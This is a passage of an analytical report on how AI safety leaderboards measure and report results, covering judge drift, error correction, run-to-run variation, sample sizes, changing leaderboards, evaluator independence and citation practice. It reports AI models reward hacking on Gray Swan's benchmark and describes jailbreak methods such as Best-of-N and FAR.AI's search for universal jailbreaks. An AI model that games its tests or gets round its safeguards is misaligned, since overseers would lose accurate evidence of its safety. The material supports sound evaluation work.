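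Evidence from outside safety testing suggests that newer judges are not always stricter, so operators cannot adjust for an update by assuming that they are. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five updates to models that grade essays and found no consistent direction of change, even within one family. Its measure of agreement rose when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Sonnet 4 and fell when Sonnet 4.6 replaced 4.5. An update can also make a judge useless for a particular task. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of a set of research proposals the same score. Its predecessor's scores had varied enough to pick out a top 30%, and 59% of that group changed with the new version.

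A judge can change without the testers deciding to change it. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, used a Gemini judge whose labels changed within a day. A Claude judge matched 95.3% of its earlier labels on the same 150 answers. The researchers then used one fixed Gemini version for all later scoring. They also used it to re-score samples of 150 older answers alongside the new ones, so that they could put both sets of results on the same scale. Leaderboard operators who have kept the models' answers can do the same or re-score everything.

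### How judge errors distort a low rate

Even a fairly accurate judge can badly overstate a low attack success rate, because most of the answers are harmless and it flags some of them by mistake. Suppose a model gives 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. The judge flags all 200, but also flags 3% of the 9,800 harmless answers, or 294. The measured attack success rate is then about 4.9%, and about 60% of the flagged answers are false alarms. A 3% false-alarm rate is realistic, since searching for refusal phrases produced a rate of 2.7% in the study by Wan and colleagues.

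The same errors make improvements look smaller than they are. If the next version of the model gives harmful answers half as often, its measured rate falls only from 4.9% to 4.0%. A model that never gave a harmful answer would still have a measured rate of 3%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a correction that statisticians developed in the 1970s. If *θ* is the true rate, *s* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, then on average

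measured rate = sθ + f(1 − θ).

Solving for the true rate gives

θ = (measured rate − f) / (s − f).

In the invented case this is (0.0494 − 0.03) / (1 − 0.03), which returns the correct 2%.

Testers have to estimate *s* and *f* from answers that people have labelled, and estimating a low rate precisely takes many labels. With 200 harmless answers, an estimated false-alarm rate of 3% has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so the corrected rate could plausibly be anything from 0 to more than 4%. Reducing the margin to half a point would take nearly 5,000 labelled answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction also becomes unstable if the judge is weak. In that case *s* and *f* are close together, and dividing by the small difference between them magnifies every error.

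Using one correction for a whole leaderboard also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every model. But the HarmBench classifier missed 5 of Llama-2's 22 harmful answers and 16 of Llama-3's 26, so a shared correction would still have made Llama-3 look too safe. Operators need labelled answers from each model they rank, or at least from each family of models.

False alarms matter even more in tests that allow many attempts and count a single flagged answer as a success. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, 100 independent attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one false alarm, even if the model refuses every time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that tries many variations of a request. Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks in one comparison, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

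### SimpleAudit and scoring without labels

Sometimes there are no human labels. For example, a Norwegian public agency choosing between language models may find no safety benchmark in Norwegian. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) introduces SimpleAudit for such cases. An auditor model questions the model under test over several turns, and a judge model rates the severity of any problem. SimpleAudit converts the average rating to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is safer.

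Without correct answers to compare against, Gautam and colleagues check the scoring in three ways, which they tried on eight Norwegian scenarios with ten runs of each combination of models:

- The score should separate a normal model from a copy whose ability to refuse they had removed. With the larger auditors and judges, a random run of the normal model scored higher than a random run of the altered copy at least 89% of the time.
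- The model under test should affect the score more than the auditor or the judge does. On a measure of explained variation, it scored 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. (These values overlap, so they need not add up to 1.)
- The score should settle as runs accumulate. For normal models, the typical distance from the ten-run average fell from 8.3 points for a single run to 0.9 for nine.

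The last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the nine runs seem to come from the same ten that make up the average. Leaving out one run of ten moves the average by a ninth of that run's distance from it. The figure would therefore have fallen to a ninth, here from 8.3 points to 0.9, however much the scores varied. The average of a fresh set of ten runs would probably be nearly 3 points from the long-run average. Gautam and colleagues draw conclusions from differences of 5 to 20 points, which are still larger than that, but the smaller differences are less reliable than the paper suggests.

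The comparison with altered models is a useful but easy test. A tool that detects when a model has lost its ability to refuse may not be able to distinguish between two well-trained models. Gautam and colleagues say that passing all three checks doesn't show that a score reflects safety in real use.

They also compared judges of different sizes with GPT-5. The smallest, with 4 billion parameters, may be practical to run locally, but it gave a "low" or "pass" rating to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 had rated critical or high. Two larger judges did so for about 10%, and GPT-5 itself did so for 4% when it judged the cases again.

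### Running the same test again

A model may answer the same request differently each time, so its score can vary between runs even with a perfect judge. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* measured this in 2025 with SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests in 44 categories. The researchers ran the whole set five times at temperature 0.7 on small versions of Llama and Mistral, both before and after fine-tuning (further training on new data). The scores varied enough that a researcher relying on a single run could have reached a different conclusion, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning.

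A model's answers to the same request could differ completely. When asked to insult Asian students, one fine-tuned Llama model criticised the user for xenophobia in one answer and called the students enemies of the nation in another.

The researchers in the study fine-tuned Llama several times on the same data with different random seeds, and two of the resulting models had harmfulness scores of 0.73 and 0.82. The difference shows how much chance in training can affect a score, which is a separate problem from whether repeated tests of the same model give the same result.

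The number of repeats a test needs depends on the temperature and the requests. In *The Instability of Safety*, the verdict from a single Llama 3.1 8B answer matched the verdict from repeated sampling 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The study recommends one run at temperature 0, three at low temperatures and more at high ones. Verdicts were unstable for 89% of copyright requests, the highest share of any category, but for none of the 15 self-harm requests. Testers with a limited budget could therefore use most of their repeats on borderline requests.

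### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical answers

*The Instability of Safety* found that between 4.9% and 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one verdict at temperature 0. A model at this setting always picks the most likely next word, so the same request should always produce the same answer. Some of the variation in verdicts was noise from the judge, and the rest probably came from the way computers do arithmetic.

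Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that a server groups requests from many users into batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which it adds numbers. When two possible next words are almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

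Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a large Qwen model the same request 1,000 times at temperature 0, asking it to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman. It got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". When the company replaced the server's arithmetic routines with "batch-invariant" ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical.

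The same fix works for refusals. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) examined 55 cases in which the verdict appeared to change with the batch. The change recurred in 22 of them with standard software, but in none with a batch-invariant version. The study also found that such changes are rare and specific to particular models, so they are unlikely to explain a large gap on a leaderboard.

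Repeated runs can also differ because servers save time by storing and reusing calculations for text they have already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, which ruled out batch effects, and had models carry out 80 multi-step tasks. With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched exactly in all ten configurations. With one popular program's default settings, between 20.0% and 28.7% of tasks went differently when rerun. On a separate set of mathematics problems, individual answers changed in both directions, but overall accuracy did not detectably change.

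Fixes exist, but they are slow. In a test by Thinking Machines Lab, batch-invariant routines raised the time for one job from 26 to 42 seconds. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed its whole batch and cut the server's output by 56%. It proposes a method called verified speculation, which avoids redesigning the routines. Testers who run open models themselves can accept the delay, but those who use a closed model through its API depend on the provider to apply a fix.

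Identical answers would make re-runs much easier to check, but scores would be no more accurate. If a model is almost evenly divided between refusing and complying, a repeatable server will return the same answer every time, and the score will not reflect how close the decision was. Repeating the test and reporting the spread is more informative and requires nothing from the provider. Judges need repeats too, because a judge at temperature 0 has the same problem.

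### How many prompts a comparison needs

A benchmark's prompts are a sample of all the harmful requests that people might make, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model fails on a share *p* of *n* independent prompts, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

The true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one.

In an invented case, model A gives 6 harmful answers to 300 prompts (2%) and model B gives 12 (4%). Their standard errors are 0.8 and 1.1 points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 1.4 points. The 95% interval for the 2-point difference runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points, which includes zero, so the test doesn't show which model is safer, even though B failed twice as often. If these are the true rates, testers would need about 1,100 prompts per model for an 80% chance of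 detecting the difference. Some of the reversals behind a high rank-flip rate may be due to sampling error alone.

Scale AI prints a margin of error for its FORTRESS scores, and METR gives 95% intervals for its time horizons. When a publisher gives only a score and the number of prompts, readers can estimate the standard error themselves. For example, a model that fails two of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests has a failure rate of 2%, with a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

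The calculation for models A and B treats their prompts as separate samples. Leaderboards usually give every model the same prompts, which can make a comparison more precise because neither model can get an easier set. The comparison then depends on the number of prompts on which only one of the two models fails. The table shows three ways the same totals of 6 and 12 could arise.

| Both fail | Only A fails | Only B fails | Standard error of the difference | Chance of a split at least this uneven between equally safe models |
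|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 12 | 1.4 points | 24% |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 1.1 points | 15% |
| 6 | 0 | 6 | 0.8 points | 3% |

In the last row, B fails on every prompt where A fails and on six others, which is fairly good evidence that A is safer. A reader can't tell from the two totals which row applies, so operators should publish results for each prompt, or at least the interval for each difference.

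*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on the same 100 harmful requests, disguised with look-alike characters. The models refused between 91% and 99% of them. The researchers first treated the models' results as independent, calculated that four identical models would show a spread this wide 12% of the time, and concluded that the spread was within the range of chance. They withdrew that conclusion after allowing for the shared prompts, which reduced the figure to 3%.

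Related prompts have the opposite effect. Suppose the 300 prompts are 60 requests, each worded in five ways. A model that refuses one wording will probably refuse the others, so the extra wordings add less information than new requests would. If each request has *m* wordings and their results have correlation *r*, *n* prompts give only as much information as *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the 300 prompts are equivalent to 100 independent ones, and the standard error of the difference between A and B rises from 1.4 to 2.4 points. Barrios and Barrios allow for this by repeatedly drawing random samples of whole pairs of related scenes and calculating the interval from the variation between samples.

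The standard error formula fails when a model gives no harmful answers, because it returns zero, as if the result were certain. Testers can instead calculate an upper limit on the true rate. A model with a true rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of giving no harmful answers to 300 independent prompts (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so zero in 300 supports a limit of about 1% with 95% confidence. This assumes the judge catches every harmful answer. If it misses half of them, the same result supports a limit of only about 2%.

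## Leaderboards that change after publication

A live leaderboard is one whose operator updates the entries, tests or scoring after first publication. The web address stays the same, so two people who cite the page a month apart may be citing different numbers. A margin of error doesn't account for these changes, because it measures only random variation within one set of runs.

### What can change

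Adding a model is usually harmless. If a score is the share of requests that produced a harmful answer, a new model changes other models' ranks but not their scores. If the operator scores models relative to each other, however, a new model can change the other scores too. Suppose the safest model in the table scores 0 on each test and the least safe scores 100. A new model that does far worse than the others on one test then pushes their scores on that test close together, so the test has less influence on how the older models rank.

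Other changes do more damage:

| Change | Old scores on each test | Old averages | How the operator can restore comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model joins or leaves | comparable, unless scores are relative | comparable, unless scores are relative | recalculate relative scores |
| A new test joins the average | comparable | not comparable | run the new test on the old models |
| New items replace old ones | not comparable | not comparable | run the old models on the new items |
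| A new judge replaces the old one | not comparable | not comparable | re-score the saved answers |
| The weights change | comparable | not comparable | recompute every average |

Reweighting the tests is the easiest change to undo, because readers can recompute the old average if the page shows the score on each test. Replacing test items is the hardest, because the operator needs new answers from old models, some of which providers may have retired.

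The operator also has to decide whether to rescore old entries. Rescoring keeps all the entries comparable but removes scores that people have already quoted. Leaving the old scores in place puts two different scales in one column. The best solution is to publish both the old and new scores, as METR did when it changed its harness and tasks.

### How a new test can reverse a ranking

The scores in this example are invented, and lower is safer.

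| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average of two | Test 3 | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 6.0 | 1 | 4.3 |
| B | 6 | 5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.7 |

Model B is safer than model A on the first two tests. When the operator adds the third, A moves ahead, although neither model has changed. A headline that A had "overtaken" B would wrongly suggest that A had improved.

B's lead was one point in total (11 against 12), so any third test on which A did better by more than one point would have reversed the order. With *n* existing tests and equal weights, a new test reverses the order if the trailing model does better on it by more than *n* times the leader's lead in the average. Changing the weights can also reverse the order. A would lead if the first test counted for more than five ninths of the two-test average.

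Adding a test could change the Risk Index's ranking. In May 2026, GLM 5.1 led Gemini 3.1 Pro by a total of 19 points over six tests, so Gemini would move ahead if it scored 20 points higher than GLM on a seventh. A gap that large is quite possible, since the two models already differ by 38 points on MASK. Claude Opus 4.7's lead over GPT-5.5 was safer, because GPT-5.5 would have to score about 45 points higher on the new test to reverse it.

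### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker has 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives its launch date as December 1, 2026. Gray Swan is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks. The front page lists each benchmark separately, with no overall score, so adding these will not reverse a ranking based on an average there.

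Anyone calculating their own average would have to deal with missing results. Gray Swan lists 54 models on its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, but only 20 on its test of reward hacking. GPT-6.2 Astra has 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon has 8.

Changes within a benchmark can still affect a ranking. The reward-hacking test puts each model through 25 scenarios, repeats each variant five times and averages the results across scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. Suppose Gray Swan added a scenario in which Astra always cheated and Fable never did. Astra's score would rise to 4.6% and Fable's would fall to 3.9%, reversing their order. This case is extreme, but one new scenario can matter a lot when scores are low. The scores are also imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% too, and Faisal gives its confidence interval as 1.2% to 7.8%.

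Gray Swan tells readers to look for a measurement date on each chart. A date for each chart is more useful than one date for the whole site, but a single date for a chart of 54 models is enough only if Gray Swan tested them all at about the same time. The front page also puts a date beside each new model report. These are probably release dates rather than measurement dates, because Gemini 4 Neon's is November 18, the day Google released it.

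The latest entry in the tracker's changelog, from December 2, adds results on version 2.0 of the indirect prompt injection benchmark for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which it labels "Gray Swan Cygnet". It also credits Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark and mentions "chart updates". The version number helps readers avoid comparing a 2.0 result with an earlier one. "Chart updates" is much less informative, since it could mean a new colour or a corrected score. A good entry would list every number that changed, with the old value, the new value and the reason.

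Gray Swan also invites readers to report errors. Because it keeps its test items private, outsiders can report little beyond visible problems, such as a wrong label or an implausible score. They would be unlikely to notice that a scenario was badly written, or that Gray Swan had replaced one without changing the version number.

### Gray Swan's independence

Faisal reports that Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written conflict-of-interest policy, but the company also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Gray Swan's *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers them comparative scores across checkpoints, safeguard configurations and rival models, and findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The company also sells developers of open models training that makes safety harder to remove. It can therefore earn money from a developer, help improve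 that developer's model and then rank it publicly.

Gray Swan has used the name Cygnet for its own safety-trained models, so the "Cygnet" entry is probably a version of Nvidia's model that Gray Swan modified or protected. If so, Gray Swan has scored its own product on its own private test, though the label at least makes the connection visible.

OpenAI announced in August 2024 that Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, had joined its board. OpenAI's models take the first four places on the reward-hacking test. None of this shows that Gray Swan favoured anyone, and Google's newest models were among the strongest against indirect prompt injection. But because the test items are private, readers have to rely more on Gray Swan's independence.

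Financial disclosure can help readers judge an evaluator's independence. The nonprofit evaluator Transluce publishes the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* reports that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. Transluce also promises to disclose whenever a developer has paid for an evaluation. Readers would learn more from the equivalent figures for Gray Swan than from knowing that a policy exists.

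Disclosure has limits, however. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects among other things that AEF-1, the evaluators' standard that Transluce's policy follows, cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report to keep its access to future models. This pressure is weaker for a tracker that tests models after release, when anyone can buy access, than for an evaluator that needs an invitation before launch, and Gray Swan does both kinds of work.

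### Why operators keep pages live

Despite these problems, a fixed table would often be worse. Gray Swan's front page lists five models from Google and OpenAI dated between November 10 and 18, 2026, and a table finished on November 9 would have missed all of them. A fixed article, such as Artificial Analysis's launch article for its Safety Index, is easier to cite but starts to go out of date immediately.

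Fixed tests can also become less useful over time, because they can leak into training data or saturate, meaning that nearly every model gets the same excellent score. For example, Grok 4 answered almost none of xAI's plain harmful requests. If several models refused them all, those requests could not be used to rank the models.

Tests of safeguards also change because attackers learn. In July 2026, FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard put the cost of finding a universal jailbreak at $58 for Grok 4.5 across every domain tested, and at more than $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* promises to add new models and raise the accompanying standard, now at version 1.0, as attacks and defences evolve.

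If FAR.AI adds a better attack, the estimated cost of breaking an unchanged model could fall from $14,000 to $500. The two figures would not be comparable as measurements of the model, but the new one would better reflect the current danger. Keeping the old figure for consistency would mislead anyone deciding whether the model is safe to use today.

Operators can publish dated editions that never change, alongside a page that they keep up to date. A researcher could then cite the July edition, while a company choosing a model could read the current page.

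### Private entries on Chatbot Arena

A live leaderboard can also mislead because of results that never reach it. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, which measures what people like and not what is safe. Users write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The operator, LMArena, now called Arena, turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method also used for sports. If two models have ratings *R*₁ and *R*₂, the chance that the first one wins is

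P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore corresponds to winning about 64% of the time.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied two million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some developers tested many versions of a model in private and could choose to publish only the best. Meta had 27 private versions on the main leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic labs had none. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena. They disclose this, and their complaint began with Cohere's experience there.

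Choosing the best result inflates a score even if every version is equally good. Each rating is the model's true strength plus some luck, so the highest of several is usually a lucky one. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is correct but does not answer the criticism, because a developer who may choose between two noisy scores will choose the higher one and so benefit unfairly from the noise.

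The size of the advantage is less certain. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. The two figures can't both be right for the same simulation, since more versions should give a larger gain. LMArena pointed out that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive.

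The two identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. As a rough estimate, the best of 27 equally good versions would then score about two standard errors, or a little over 20 points, too high. More votes would reduce this error. Luck alone therefore probably added much less than 100 points, though still enough to move a model up several places where scores are close.

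Real differences between versions matter more, and new votes do not remove them. Two versions of another Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. LMArena argued that helping developers find their best model is good. That is reasonable if the developer releases the version it tested and the version that wins votes is also better for users.

### Removed models and unequal data

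The study also found that LMArena had, without notice, almost stopped including 205 of the 243 models in contests, while its official list of retired models had only 47. Removing models can affect the remaining ratings, because Bradley-Terry uses shared opponents to compare models that never meet. If too many of those opponents disappear, the comparison becomes unreliable.

Developers also received unequal amounts of data from users. OpenAI's models received an estimated 20.4% and Google's 19.2%. LMArena accused the researchers of undercounting open models, which it said made up 40.9% of the leaderboard, not 8.8%. Most of this dispute is about definitions. In the paper, fully open-source models received 8.9% of the data and models with only their weights released received 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

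Singh and colleagues also disagreed with LMArena about whether this data helps developers raise their scores. When they increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result is weak evidence about human votes. This makes the experiment less conclusive about the Arena itself, but it still shows that training on a leaderboard's kind of prompts can greatly improve a score on similar prompts. Private items protect against this only if developers don't receive those items, or close copies, through another service.

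### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, a Meta model called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" reached second place on the Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled it experimental, but many users mistook it for the version they could download, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model "to optimize for human preference".

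LMArena released more than 2,000 of the contests involving Meta's Maverick model so that people could judge for themselves. The Decoder (2025) reported that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena then tested the ordinary version, which ranked 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

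Luck can't plausibly explain a fall of 30 places. The leaderboard had correctly recorded that voters liked the experimental model, but people credited a different model because of the experimental one's name. Publishing the contests did more to settle the matter than correcting the rank, because readers could see what voters had rewarded.

### What has changed since

LMArena (2025) revised its policy on May 27, a few weeks after the study appeared. The version of April 30, 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), goes a good deal further than the practices Singh and colleagues described:

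- Arena has logged changes to its method in a public changelog since July 2025.
- It keeps a public list of the models it has retired from contests.
- It publishes its ranking code and some of its data.
- A developer that launches a model early on Arena must confirm in writing that it is identical to the version it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released one.
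- A model that was tested anonymously has a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after release.

The rule on preliminary scores is broader than LMArena's first proposal, which would have applied only when a developer tested more than 10 models in parallel. It is also vaguer, because it requires only "enough" new votes, while the proposal required 2,000.

Arena did not adopt the study's two most important recommendations, to publish every private score and to limit each developer to a fixed number of versions, such as three at a time. Developers may still test several anonymous versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a model during testing. New votes after release remove most of the advantage of choosing a version that scored well by luck, but readers can't see how many versions a developer tried.

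### Selective entry and safety scores

There appears to be no documented case of a developer testing many private versions on a safety leaderboard and publishing only the best result. Developers have less opportunity to do this because CAIS and Gray Swan run the tests themselves. If they run the tests again on the released model, a private version's lucky score doesn't carry over.

A developer could still choose a version that happens to suit a particular test. Gray Swan sells scores across checkpoints, and its priority benchmarks for customers include indirect prompt injection, which the public tracker also covers. A customer could use those scores to make its model safer, as intended, or to pick the checkpoint that best resists Gray Swan's style of attack. Either use would improve the public result, but picking a checkpoint this way would not make the model safer against other attackers.

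Gray Swan's public competitions also test models anonymously. Gray Swan says it tested 26 models in the competition that ended on November 27, 2026, but it ranks only 24. The other two may have been unreleased, or may have had too few attempts to score. Gray Swan could explain the omission beside the table. Safety leaderboards could also publish how many private tests each developer ran on the same benchmark before release, even if they kept the scores confidential.

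### How to cite a live result

The citation that Gray Swan suggests consists of its name, the tracker's name and the web address. That credits the source, but it doesn't identify a result, since all three will stay the same when the numbers change. A fuller citation could look like this:

GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs on the Reward Hacking benchmark in Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker (mean of 25 scenarios, lower is safer). The latest changelog entry is dated December 2, 2026. A citation of this score should include that date, the benchmark version, the measurement date shown on the chart, the date of access and a link to an archived copy. It should also list the model snapshot, endpoint, harness, reasoning effort and judge, with "not stated" if the version or any of these configuration details is missing.

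The measurement date identifies the system that the provider was running, and the date of access identifies the state of the leaderboard. Writing "not stated" is better than leaving a field out, because it shows that the source did not give the information.

The citation also needs to state what the percentage counts. Faisal reports that attacks on Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded in "94.3% of 15 attempts". No whole number of successes out of 15 gives 94.3%, so the figure is probably the share of scenarios in which at least one of 15 attempts succeeded. In Gray Swan's November competition, 11.4% of single attempts against the same model succeeded, but the two figures aren't directly comparable.

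An archived copy of a leaderboard should include the data as well as the page, because web archives sometimes save the text around an interactive chart without the numbers in it. Gray Swan offers its data for download under a licence that lets anyone republish it with credit, so a researcher can store the file with the citation. If the leaderboard reports an average, the file should contain the score on every test, so that later readers can recalculate the average if the weights change. Anyone comparing two models should take both scores from the same archived copy, unless the changelog shows that the test, items and judge stayed the same between copies.

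## Measured, copied, estimated and illustrative figures

A single table can contain numbers produced in very different ways. The table below could appear on a slide comparing AI companies. Higher numbers mean greater safety in both columns.

| Company | HarmBench score | Cost to break safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.98 | $14,200 |
| Anthropic | 0.92 | $14,200 |
| Google | 0.65 | $278 |
| xAI | 0.40 | $58 |
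| Z.ai | | |
| Example Corp | 0.75 | $5,000 |

Example Corp does not exist, and its numbers are made up. The other numbers are real, but the HarmBench scores are copied and the costs are estimates. The scores and costs also belong to different models, since 0.40 is Grok 4's score and $58 is the cost for Grok 4.5. The $14,200 figure should read "more than $14,200." Readers cannot tell any of this from the table.

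### Who ran what, on which system, and when

A measured figure comes from running a stated test on a stated system. A copied figure comes from someone else's report and was often produced with a different configuration. An estimated figure is calculated by combining other measurements with a model or an assumption. An illustrative figure is an example that shows a format or an argument and does not come from a test.

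Asking who ran what, on which system and when will usually tell them apart.

| Kind | Typical answer | What to ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | The publisher ran this test on this model. | Which version, settings and date? |
| Copied | Someone else ran it, perhaps on an older version. | Does the original row name the same model? |
| Estimated | Someone ran a related test and calculated this number from it. | What did they count, and what did they assume? |
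| Illustrative | Nobody ran anything. | Why does the example need a number? |

The same number can be measured in one table and copied in another. Grok 4's score of 0.40 is measured on the HELM Safety leaderboard and copied in the Future of Life Institute's sheet. Simple arithmetic does not change a figure's status, so an average of measured scores still counts as measured. If CAIS had filled in Qwen's missing Agent Red Teaming score with a guess, Qwen's average would have become an estimate.

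MLCommons measured how well 39 AI systems resist jailbreaks and removed their names before publishing the results. Thirty-five systems received a lower grade under attack than in ordinary use, and six of those dropped by two grade levels. The results are useful evidence about the industry, but without the names, nobody can use them to choose a model, and an outside team would not know which systems to re-test.

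A measured figure may also be less certain than it looks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra. The page first listed the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then as 2%, and by the next day as 4.2% again. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the checkpoint, the harness and the run. That may be true, but a few points is as large as the rate itself. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI had not even published the number of test items, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

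### Copied figures and outdated versions

A copied score can easily stay in use after the model it describes has been replaced. The coverage table that Stanford CRFM published with HELM Safety in 2024 distinguished results for current models from those for earlier versions. It covered 24 models and five benchmarks, with a circle in each cell instead of a score. A full circle meant that the model's developer or the benchmark's creators had reported a result for that model. A half-filled circle meant that they had tested only a previous version, and an empty circle meant no evaluation.

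The table was meant to show how much was missing. Stanford CRFM cited a survey that found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, only 12 of which had been used on state-of-the-art models by March 2024. Stanford CRFM then ran all five tests on all 24 models itself.

The half-filled circle is the most useful part of the design because it lets an editor include an older version's result without presenting it as the new version's. A table with only ticks and blanks doesn't allow this. Versions are easy to confuse when they share a name. Anthropic released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one in June 2024 and one in October, and Stanford CRFM had to stress that its results were for the June version.

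Independent coverage has grown since then. HELM Safety's version 1.17.0 has results for 81 models, according to Stanford AIMS Lab. Developers themselves still report few results on shared safety tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) has two tables of the benchmarks that developers reported for seven leading models. The capability table has ticks in 36 of 63 cells. The safety and responsible AI table has ticks in five cells, and Claude Opus 4.5 is the only model with more than two of them.

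These counts are not comparable with those in the 2024 table, which also included results from benchmark creators. Stanford HAI also says that developers test safety internally but rarely report results on shared benchmarks. Anyone comparing new models on a shared safety test will therefore usually have to copy scores from a leaderboard.

The Future of Life Institute documented its copied scores well in November 2025. Its HELM Safety sheet names each model and gives the leaderboard's release number, the release date and the date of copying. It marks GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max as "Model not evaluated". Each average equals the mean of the five scores beneath it, which makes a copying error less likely.

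Its companion sheet, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025), instead fills the same gap in the Z.ai and Alibaba columns with scores for other models, GLM-4.5-Air (0.55) and a version of Qwen3 235B (0.79). This is legitimate because the sheet names the models. But someone who copied only "Z.ai, 0.55" would be attributing an older model's score to the company's newest one.

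A copied figure should change only if the original changes or the copier switches sources. OpenAI's Astra page gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 87.8% on a mathematics test, then 78%, and the next day 83%. Forlini reports that rivals' scores on such pages usually come from published leaderboards, but does not explain the changes. Citing the source beside each score would have shown whether OpenAI had switched leaderboards. CAIS put its own SWE-Bench Pro results and the developers' in separate columns, which made the origin of the figures much clearer.

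### How FAR.AI estimates the cost of an attack

FAR.AI's AI Security Leaderboard counts an attack as a universal jailbreak if it succeeds on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* how FAR.AI arrived at the cost of finding such an attack.

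The evaluation tested each model against 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations that an expert chose. Each combination was first tried on eight requests per domain. Those that succeeded on at least half were tried on 24 more requests, and those that passed that round were tried on all 72.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Published cost |
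|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,200 |

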